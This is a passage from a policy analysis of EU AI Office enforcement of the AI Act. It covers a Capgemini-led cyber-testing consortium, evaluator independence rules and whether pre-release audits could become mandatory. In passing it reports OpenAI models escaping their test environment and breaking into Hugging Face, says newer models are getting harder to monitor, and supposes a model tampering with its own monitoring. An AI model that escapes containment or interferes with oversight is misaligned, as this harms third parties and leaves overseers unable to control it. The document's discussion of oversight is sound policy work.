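Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, the number may have doubled because the total grew. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with about 700 in 2025, when the total was roughly 50,000 at most. The share for 2026 could also rise, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months after its discovery.

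The figures don't measure the number of attacks or the damage they did. A single flaw might let a gang into one dental practice or into thousands of hospitals. The figures also don't measure how often the attackers themselves used AI, so the consortium could not derive the "chance of success" in a risk model from them.

Glasswing's early results support the Commission's emphasis on repairs. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Publishing a patch can temporarily help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. A hospital that takes three months to install updates is exposed for all of that time.

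### Enforcement since 2 August

When the Commission's new powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen's reply to Parliament had put the safety unit at more than 40. These small differences may come from counting on different dates.

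According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, which would enlarge the AI Office by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's budget for 2027. The office therefore probably began enforcement without them, although McNeil's report for the Associated Press made the hires sound imminent.

It did gain a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says Abate will support its scientific work on these models, including testing and evaluation. The scientific panel had also recently met for the first time.

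#### Ways to report a problem

The Commission offers a general complaint tool, in addition to an anonymous whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model. According to PPC Land, anyone can use the general tool, but they must identify themselves and can only report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

The Commission launched the whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), earlier than much of the August coverage suggests. Contractors and shareholders can use it, as well as employees. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, an engineer at the provider could have used it to alert the AI Office before the company published anything.

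None of the three channels quite suits an independent security researcher who discovers that a model can break into hospital networks, since the researcher might not work with the provider or build on its model. The researcher could still write to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, but a clear public route would be better because independent researchers find many of the problems that companies miss.

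#### The first information requests

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes them in an IAPP article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

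This fits the expectation in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) that the office would probably begin with priorities such as safety and security. It is also a cautious start, because a request for information takes the office little effort, does not commit it to further action, and produces written answers that it can check later, with the consortium's help if necessary.

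By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of a model, a request for measures or a fine under these powers. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it has taken none of these steps. Mätzler's article appeared on 2 December, more than three months after the requests went out, and an evaluation could stay confidential for just as long. A fine would also be surprising this early, because the Commission must first gather evidence and let the provider respond.

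Some researchers and civil-society groups want the Commission to move faster. In a letter before August, they urged it to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet suggested concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, and named cyber risks as a possible starting point.

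Political pressure from the United States works against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the leading AI providers are also American, so the Commission might reasonably want very strong evidence, including good technical tests, before it fines one of them.

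### What contractors can do about the staff shortage

Providers release new models quickly. Anthropic's announcements between April and October 2026 mention at least five models or versions newer than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic is only one of the providers the office supervises. A team of 36 or 38 people can't examine each new version in depth, especially since it also has to consider biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

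The consortium can help most with hands-on testing. The need for testing will rise and fall with important model releases, so contractors suit this work better than permanent staff, provided the contract lets the office call on them quickly.

The contract's estimated budget could pay for about three full-time people. If a fifth of the 38-person safety team worked on cyber offence, the contract would increase that group from about eight people to eleven. The extra people would be a real help with testing, but they would hardly change how many providers the office can investigate at once.

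An investigation also involves a lot of work that the office can't delegate to contractors. Its staff have to decide which provider to question, consult the member states before an evaluation, negotiate for access, and judge whether a provider's safeguards are good enough. The Commission has to take the decision and defend it in court. Contractors can draft technical questions and explain their results, but more test results give the same officials more to read and decide. If the office were short mainly of lawyers and case handlers, very productive testers could even add to the backlog.

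More testers could not have solved this summer's problems either. If OpenAI had shared its records, the consortium could have told the AI Office how the OpenAI models got out of their test environment, but it could not have made OpenAI report the break-in sooner or persuaded the US government to let Europeans use Mythos 5.

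## The consortium's members, their expertise and their independence

The consortium can help the AI Office most with hands-on testing, so the best qualification for the contract would be a record of testing advanced models for hacking ability. The three members have plenty of experience in cybersecurity and measurement, but there is less evidence that they have run such tests.

### The members' records

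Capgemini already helps protect the EU's own computer systems. In December, Capgemini (2025) announced that it, Airbus Protect, PwC and NVISO would provide cybersecurity services to 71 EU institutions, bodies and agencies under a four-year contract called FREIA. The group won all three lots of the tender, and its work includes security operations, incident response, governance and risk management.

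Incident response is defensive work, but people who handle real intrusions could play the defenders in a mock network, a role missing from the published tests of GPT-6 Astra. They would also know which alarms a hospital's IT staff would notice, and could help estimate how often real attacks fail. However, incident response gives them no practice in elicitation.

Capgemini's British contracts are closer to the work in Lot 2. Its work for AISI has shown it how a government tests advanced models. But the later contract ended a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and methods that suited the models of early 2025 would probably underestimate today's models.

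Wavestone has a contract to help build a reporting platform for ENISA, which shows that the EU security agency trusts it with a sensitive project. This work requires knowledge of software and security, but not of how to get an AI model to attack a network. Wavestone will probably contribute most to the risk models, since Capgemini's release lists cyber risk management among the consortium's strengths.

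LNE evaluates and certifies AI systems and takes part in INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. A measurement laboratory is good at getting two testers to reach the same result, so LNE seems well suited to writing the reference procedure. But certification usually involves checking a product against fixed requirements, and the best way to draw out a model's hacking ability can change within months.

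Capgemini does not mention any earlier test of an advanced model in its release. Its head of Southern Europe, Andrea Falleni, refers more generally to scientific rigour, operational expertise and experience with trustworthy AI. The consortium's bid presumably gave more detail, and some of the consortium's work may be confidential. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop on evaluators with employee-like access, asks how to take non-public work into account when assessing an evaluator's track record.

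### How specialist testers compare

Irregular and AISI have both tested GPT-6 Astra, and they publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their work, including weaknesses such as the setup error in Zero Energy. Capgemini's announcement does not include enough detail to judge the consortium in the same way.

However, outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In feedback on the Commission's draft rules for evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote that outside evaluators can typically use a model only through its programming interface, and cannot examine its weights (its parameters) or its activations (the numbers it computes while working). Access to these could help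 testers find out whether a model is hiding an ability.

The AI Office can demand much better access for a formal evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to request source code, weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Office can also make the provider switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

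A less experienced team with this access might find things that a specialist using the ordinary interface would miss. The consortium can also learn from other evaluators. AISI describes joint guidance for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and improving elicitation step by step. This guidance can't replace practice, but it should help a new team avoid basic mistakes.

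### Does the consortium count as an independent expert?

Experts the Commission appoints to carry out an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, set out in Article 68(2). They must have relevant expertise, be able to work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models.

These criteria suit individuals better than companies. The European Commission (2025) specified in its call for panel members that it would appoint people in a personal capacity, and it reports that most of those it chose work in academia. A professor can give up consulting for a two-year term on the panel, but a company as large as Capgemini can hardly stop doing business with AI providers for one small contract.

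The mention of AI systems makes the independence criterion very broad. A company that develops a recruitment tool using AI and sells it under its own name is a provider of an AI system. Capgemini's business includes building AI into its clients' operations, so it may well be a provider too, in which case it would not be independent of all providers. A strict reading of the criterion would probably exclude most large technology consultancies.

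The 2026 regulation gives the Commission more room for judgement. In assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account:

- any shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission has to consider these ties, but the regulation does not make any of them automatically disqualifying.

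The final text is stricter than the March 2026 draft. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft covered contracts from the previous 12 months with the provider under evaluation. A consultancy's contract with OpenAI would therefore have counted in an evaluation of OpenAI but not in one of Anthropic. The final text covers both cases, which makes sense because a consultancy could also favour its partner by being harsh on a competitor.

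#### From contractor to appointed expert

The Commission can find experts through a call for expressions of interest or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also use a procedure under Article 167 of the EU's Financial Regulation, which PPC Land says covers service contracts. This procedure might fit the consortium, because Lot 2 came from a public tender that mentions Article 92 and includes red-teaming. The Commission could therefore argue that it does not need another competition.

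The European Commission's contract notice doesn't mention appointing anyone as an expert, and bidding closed almost 11 months before the Commission adopted the detailed independence rules. The consortium can probably advise and build tests under its existing contract, but to carry out a formal evaluation it would need a separate appointment, with a declaration of interest and an independence check.

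If the consortium writes a test and AI Office staff run it, the rules for appointed experts do not apply to the consortium, even though the author of a test can influence the result as much as the person running it. For example, the author could fill a mock network with software that one company's models handle badly, or set a threshold just above the score of a partner's model. The AI Office could guard against such bias by reviewing each test and trying it on models from several providers before using it in a case.

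Providers can send the Commission reasoned objections to an appointed expert's independence or qualifications. The Commission may end the appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Few objections are likely to meet that standard, but a provider could raise a failed objection again in court if the Commission fines it.

### Commercial ties

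Capgemini's release refers to a strong "ecosystem" of partners without naming any. The company sells AI projects to businesses and needs a supplier for the models, so it very likely has a commercial relationship with at least one of the big providers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Mistral. Wavestone advises companies on digital technology and could easily have such ties too. The Commission therefore needs a full list of both companies' partnerships, resale agreements and joint projects, because checking only who owns them would miss most of the relevant ties.

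Even a modest partnership could be worth far more to Capgemini than Lot 2. If 1% of its revenue came from projects that use one provider's models, that would be €225 million a year, more than 100 times the contract's entire estimated budget. This could influence the assessment even if nobody at Capgemini ordered a lenient test. A manager might hesitate to send the AI Office a damaging report about an important partner while the evidence was still uncertain.

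Capgemini and Wavestone also have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because both sell cybersecurity services and frightening findings about AI could bring them customers. A partnership with a provider creates the opposite incentive, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Compliance advice is another problem. Capgemini cites compliance among the expertise it brings to the AI Office. If the same people also advised a model provider, they could help it prepare for a procedure or private test they had written. They could do this without sharing any documents, just by telling the provider which weaknesses to fix first.

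#### Conflicts of interest and confidentiality

The contract notice does not mention conflicts of interest, and its only confidentiality requirement is that newly developed tools be private to the Commission. Commission contracts normally contain clauses on both subjects, so the consortium probably has more obligations than the notice lists. A general duty to report conflicts would not be enough, because people would disagree about whether a partnership counts as one. It would be clearer to forbid the consortium's team from advising model providers during the contract and for a fixed period afterwards.

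The 2026 regulation doesn't impose such a break even on appointed experts. They must stay independent during their appointment and keep what they learn confidential, but the article on experts does not restrict where they work next. By contrast, lawyers and technical experts whom a provider hires to read the Commission's unredacted files must report it if they go to work for that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

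The European Commission's November call suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotating individuals for evaluators who work inside a provider. The same precautions would make sense for the Commission's own contractors if they see a provider's source code or unreleased models.

### The AI Office's own yardstick

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October. Evaluators should know the field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants suggested improvements to the criteria for financial and management independence,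 so these were probably among the harder ones to define.

The system does not bind the consortium. The European Commission explained in its *Call for participants* (2026) for that workshop that it concerned evaluators whom providers hire under the Code of Practice and was not meant to cover experts appointed under Article 92. Still, it would be awkward for the AI Office to demand more independence from a provider's evaluator than from its own contractor.

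By these criteria, the consortium looks strong on cybersecurity. Its evaluation skills are harder to judge, though LNE's measurement expertise and Capgemini's work for AISI count in its favour. Managerial influence is probably a minor concern, since LNE is a public body and neither consultancy is a subsidiary of a model developer. Financial influence is the main uncertainty, and outsiders usually can't see the contract details needed to resolve it.

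Interface, a think tank, has called for the AI Office to set up a clear accreditation scheme to ensure evaluators' competence, independence and integrity. If the office applied such a scheme to its own contractors and published the results, outsiders could judge those contractors without having to rely on a press release.

### A large consultancy or a small specialist

The best argument for a large consultancy is that it can supply people when the AI Office needs them. The budget would pay for about three full-time people, or 36 person-months a year. Capgemini could use all of that time by sending 12 people for three months after several important releases, while a specialist firm with 15 employees would have to drop almost all its other work to do the same. A company that protects EU institutions should also have secure computers and staff who are used to handling confidential information.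 The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and the summer's incidents showed how much harm a badly isolated test could do.

Twelve security consultants who have never tested an AI agent might learn less in three months than two specialists would in a few weeks. Few people can get the best performance out of a new model, and Capgemini has to compete for them with AI companies and government institutes. The AI Office should ask who will do the work and what they have tested before. If the answers are disappointing, the consortium could hire a specialist as a subcontractor, provided its contract allows this.

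LNE strengthens the case for this consortium. If the Commission fines a provider, it will need careful records and a method that another laboratory can repeat, and testing laboratories like LNE routinely produce both. As a public body, LNE may also be better placed than its partners to run the final tests, though it would still have to disclose any AI providers among its certification customers.

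The most serious argument against using a large consultancy is that its commercial ties could make its findings hard to believe. If the consortium reported that a partner's model was harmless, outsiders could not tell whether the model was weak, the test was poor or the testers were lenient, especially if the test were private.

Specialists have this problem too, and some may depend more heavily on a single provider. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, so the Commission would have had to examine its independence too. A specialist that earned €2 million of its €5 million revenue from one AI company would lose 40% of its income if that company left. In the earlier example, Capgemini would lose 1%, so it could more easily afford to offend a partner, even though it would lose much more money.

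The AI Office could check the consortium's competence by asking it to repeat an experiment. If AISI lent it Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 3 of 12 runs under the same conditions instead of all 12, the likely cause would be the consortium's elicitation. At the median price AISI paid, 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in computing. Independence is harder to test, but the office could occasionally have a second team repeat the consortium's work on a partner's model, without telling the consortium which results would be checked.

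## Whether audits before release could become mandatory

The consortium's skill and independence would matter far more if a model needed its approval before release. The subheading of Woollacott's ITPro report raises a similar possibility, that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. No current rule gives the consortium such a role, but most of the leading providers have already promised to let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

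### What providers must do now

People use the word "audit" for several checks that differ in who orders them and whether they can hold up a release:

| Check | Who does it | Is it compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own tests | The provider | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Only if the provider decides the risk is too high |
| External evaluation under the Code of Practice | An outside evaluator whom the provider chooses | For signatories, with two exceptions | Not by itself |
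| Commission evaluation under Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The provider must cooperate if the office asks | Not by itself, but it can lead to restrictions |
| Licence | A public authority | No such system exists | Yes |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the tests in the first row but sets no date for them. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, providers should evaluate a model, in particular before first placing it on the market, through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. The Commission was probably referring to this in July when it stated that advanced models must undergo evaluation before reaching the EU market.

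Companies have to show that they comply, but they don't need anyone to agree that they do before they launch. Headlines such as The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* (2026) can easily make this requirement sound like licensing.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as copied online by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to do a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. They also run quicker checks during development, which can be automated and need not meet the same standard.

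### The Code's rule on outside evaluators

The first draft of the Code would have given the AI Office a larger role in testing before release. The Decoder reported that the draft would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester.

In the final version, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The rule is part of the standards for full assessments, so it normally applies before release. A provider is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

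The first exception is useful for small updates. If a provider has fully assessed a model and then releases a cheaper version that is no better at hacking, paying outsiders to repeat the cyber tests would achieve little. A provider could also compare its new model with one on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, but a model no more dangerous than that one probably isn't much of a worry by now.

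The second exception could cause more trouble. Very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). If several providers launch models in the same month, some may truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available. The AI Office's planned system for scoring evaluators could make this worse at first, since fewer evaluators would meet stricter criteria.

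Outside evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A provider might consider a week of API access appropriate when the evaluator wants two months and the model's weights.

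The evaluator also cannot veto a release. If it reports that a model can break into a defended hospital network, the provider can still judge the risk acceptable because it believes its safeguards will keep attackers from using that ability, and launch the model. The AI Office can challenge that judgement later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, which would help the AI Office make such a challenge.

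### Can the Commission evaluate an unreleased model?

The AI Act does not clearly let the European Commission evaluate models before release. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, but the Act's definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a literal reading, the AI Office cannot demand access to a model that a company is still developing. Stan's August article for The Next Web nonetheless states that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

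The European Commission's published answers to common questions fit the literal reading. In them, the Commission says the rules apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It does not mention a power to inspect models still in the laboratory.

There are good arguments for a wider reading, at least for a model that is nearly ready. Once a company has finished a model and set a launch date, it is hard to call all its work on the model research or development. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission before release in many cases, and to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The office would find these duties hard to enforce if it could never examine a model before launch.

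The strongest support for the view that audits before release could become mandatory comes from the procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July. Article 5(3) of these rules lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. The rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

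Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday, and the Thursday before, a whistleblower tells the AI Office that the company skipped its adversarial testing. The Commission could try to block the launch until it knows more. The company might argue in court that the Act let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, but not create a new power to keep products off the market. That argument has some basis, because the Act refers only to *requesting* that a provider restrict a model, and a procedural regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does.

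Article 5(3) is about blocking a model, not testing it, so it does not settle what Article 92 covers. Some models that the public would call unreleased are already on the market in the legal sense, such as one that a few dozen EU partners can use through an API.

Stan's claim is therefore too broad. The AI Office can evaluate a model that only selected customers can use. It can probably examine a finished model shortly before launch, but probably not one still in development. Even if a court accepted the widest reading, the office would be allowed, but not required, to examine every model, and providers would not have to wait for it to do so before releasing a model.

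### How a duty could arise

The contract with Capgemini cannot make audits before release mandatory. The European Commission describes the tender as technical assistance for AI safety, and a service contract binds only the parties that sign it. Even if the consortium wrote an excellent hacking test, OpenAI would have no new duty to submit its models for testing.

The consortium's work could still make existing duties stricter in practice. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art. If the consortium's reference procedure allowed a model 100 million tokens per attempt and a provider allowed only 10 million, the AI Office could argue that the provider's test was out of date. The provider would then have to run a better test, but could do so itself. The EU would have to use one of the routes below to make an outside audit compulsory.

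#### A revised Code of Practice

Independent experts would draft a new version with comments from providers and others, and the Commission would assess whether it covers the Act's duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review around July 2027.

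The Commission does not appear to have started one, although its workshops on evaluators look like preparation. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, wants future versions to give more detail on external evaluation before and after deployment, and to give evaluators legal protection.

A revised Code could remove the exceptions, set a minimum level of access for evaluators and specify how much time they get. But a company that disliked it could refuse to sign, as Meta did with the current Code, and since July the Commission can no longer make a code valid for everyone.

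If the AI Office found the Code inadequate, the Commission could take the stronger step of imposing common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55. These rules would bind Meta too. Recital 114 mentions external testing, so the Commission could try to include it in them. Providers would probably object that this added a new duty instead of explaining an existing one. The office has given no public sign that it considers the Code inadequate.

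The AI Office has also started to describe outside evaluation as part of the Act. In an October report, the European Commission called the involvement of external evaluators a key element of managing systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b). That provision requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but does not mention external evaluators. If the Commission relied on this reading in a case, a company that had used no external evaluators might have to explain why, though one sentence on a web page would be weak support for a fine.

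#### Harmonised standards

The Commission would ask the European standards organisations to write a standard. Committees of experts, many from industry, would draft and vote on it, and the Commission would then publish a reference to it. A provider that followed the standard would get the presumption of conformity that the Code doesn't give.

No harmonised standard for models with systemic risk appears to exist yet, and the EU has been slow to finish other AI standards. Christoph explains that the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards for them weren't ready. A standard would also be voluntary, so a provider could prove its compliance another way, though it would have to explain more.

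#### Measures against a single provider

This is the only route for which the Commission already has all the legal tools. Article 93 (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024) lets it ask one company for safeguards or restrictions, or make the company's own commitments binding. Christoph compares the binding commitments with EU competition law, where companies often offer changes to end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

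If an evaluation showed that a provider had badly underestimated a model's hacking ability, the provider might try to avoid a restriction by promising that an approved outsider would test its next three models before launch. Once the Commission accepted the promise, those audits would be compulsory for that company, and the consortium's results might have led to them.

The Commission is still at an early stage. After its first information requests in August, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about this year's safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could lead to an evaluation, but the Commission has not announced one.

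#### An amended Act

A licence for all providers would need a new law. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text. This can take less than a year when everyone faces a deadline. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, Parliament voted for it in June 2026, and it became law in July.

That law, however, was meant to make compliance easier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the changes support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. A licence would be much more controversial, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed one. When Virkkunen presented the cybersecurity plan in July, she ruled out new legislation to accompany it.

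ITPro's prediction could therefore come true, but it is misleading about the cause. In the next year or two, compulsory audits seem most likely to take the form of a binding commitment from one provider. The consortium could supply evidence for such a commitment, but the Commission could seek one without a new programme.

### Embedded evaluation

An audit just before launch lets outsiders examine a finished model only briefly. The AI Office is now considering embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over a much longer period. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Applicants have to submit a proposal, and the office particularly wants to hear from people who have done such evaluations or will do so soon.

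In its invitation, the office asks questions but does not propose making audits mandatory. On qualifications, it asks whether embedded evaluators need their own public grading system and whether a regulator should do the grading.

Its questions on access are more detailed, covering training data, incident records, models that a company uses only internally, and advance notice of new training methods. The office also asks how evaluators could widen an assessment after it has started, and who would settle the resulting disputes. If evaluators testing a model's hacking ability found signs that it had tampered with its own monitoring, a fixed scope might stop them from investigating.

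The office asks when a provider may delay a report's publication or remove material from it. It also asks whether the report should state what the provider removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

Two large providers have already answered some of these questions for themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR would get access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

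OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more points of view, so a mistake by one team is less likely to go unnoticed. The METR staff at Anthropic seem freer to investigate a problem as far as they need to, though confirming this would require seeing the full agreements. Both companies chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements, whereas bank examiners work for a public authority and can't be dismissed by the bank they examine.

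The first results at Anthropic show why redactions matter. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see the conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

In September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators. It asks for evaluators from several organisations at each company, with protection from retaliation and the same access as highly privileged employees. Redactions would have to be limited in time and purpose. They would still be allowed for intellectual property, so these conditions might not have stopped Anthropic from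 redacting as it did.

The signatories include the heads of FAR.AI and SaferAI, both of which work for the AI Office on biological and chemical risks. Under the letter's conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. A large consultancy might find that condition hard to meet.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

Many people want more outside testing, but fewer have asked for a licence. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which work on AI policy and safety, wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. They also want the Commission to be ready to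 go as far as fining providers and removing their models from the market. The current Act allows all of this.

The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers take a similar position in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November. They would let low-risk uses of AI proceed quickly but want stronger testing for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

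Some providers also want outside evaluators, at least in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in September, along with an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted had been EU law since August 2025. The evaluators' letter also links to posts by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as examples of industry support for embedding.

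A few days later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up Amodei's theme and called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). But her plans fell far short of a licensing requirement. She intended to support the industry's own efforts and invite the main companies for talks about this, The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported.

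The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, sets out the industry's more cautious position. It accepts that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge, but maintains that they can complement but not replace a company's internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems best. Its report does not cover assessments for regulators, so it is not a direct argument against compulsory audits. Meta went further and rejected the whole Code, including its rule on outside evaluators.

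#### Delay and cost

The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. If 10 providers each released 10 new versions a year, licensing every version would require 100 audits. The consortium's estimated budget pays for roughly 670 working days a year, which is less than seven days per audit for cyber risks, even if the team did nothing else. Releases would be delayed for months, including those of models that hospitals could use to find their own security weaknesses.

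A sensible rule would exempt minor updates, as the Code does, and give auditors a deadline. With 15 major releases a year, the same team would have about 45 working days for each. That is enough time for a serious cyber test, but the other risks would need testers too.

Skilled testers and the provider's own engineers would probably cost far more than the computing. The expense would be negligible for a giant company but might matter to a small European developer.

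The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) cite the act as a precedent for external evaluation of AI models. The act's audits cover services that are already running, so the EU could make audits of AI models mandatory without requiring companies to wait for the results before release.

#### Secrecy

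Providers fear that outsiders will leak trade secrets or, worse, the model itself. The risk is real, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone else thieves could trick or bribe. Tlaie and Farrell discuss technical safeguards that let evaluators study a model's inner workings remotely while protecting the provider's data. If these safeguards work well, providers still need to design the access carefully, but secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it.

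#### Immature tests

A licence needs a pass mark, which is hard to set while so little evidence links test scores to real attacks. If a model passed only because testers failed to bring out its full capabilities, the provider could advertise an official approval that meant very little, and the Commission would share the blame if something went wrong.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. This is the best argument against a licence at the moment, but a poor one against outside testing, because a provider's own tests have the same weaknesses and the provider also has an interest in a favourable result.

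#### Models in use before release

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. An audit just before a launch can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier, while the company is still testing the model. Companies also use their best models for their own research before releasing them to customers.

Embedded evaluators could monitor a company during this period, which makes them more useful than a release audit for finding risks inside the company. They could not entirely replace the audit, because evaluators who see a danger have no power to stop a launch.

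#### Open-weight models

The case for an audit before release is strongest when a company plans to let anyone download a model's weights, because it can't take back the copies and users can remove the safeguards.

A European audit rule would be hardest to enforce for open-weight models. A developer with no office or customers in the EU could ignore the rule and post the weights on a foreign website, where people in Europe could still download them. The duty would then fall mainly on companies that want to do business in Europe, some of which keep their weights secret anyway. Auditing open-weight models from developers that comply would still be worthwhile, though it couldn't be expected to keep every dangerous model out of Europe.

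### British and American practice

Britain tests many advanced models before release, though no law requires it. AISI concentrates on systems likely to match or exceed the best existing ones, and argues that a state body can bring national security knowledge to the work. It has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Through that cooperation, it has built years of experience with their newest models. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but has barely begun to use them.

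The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works largely through agreements with developers. But the US government showed with its June order to Anthropic that it can stop a model without an audit system and, by Anthropic's account, without detailing its concern. A European provider facing an Article 93 request would at least have a chance to see the evidence and contest it.

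The EU, Britain and the United States belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI, according to Christoph. Von der Leyen promised in September to work more closely with Britain and Canada on AI safety. Whether AISI could share the results of its pre-release tests would depend on its agreements with the companies. If it could, the AI Office might learn before launch that a model was dangerous, without having to settle whether Article 92 applies.
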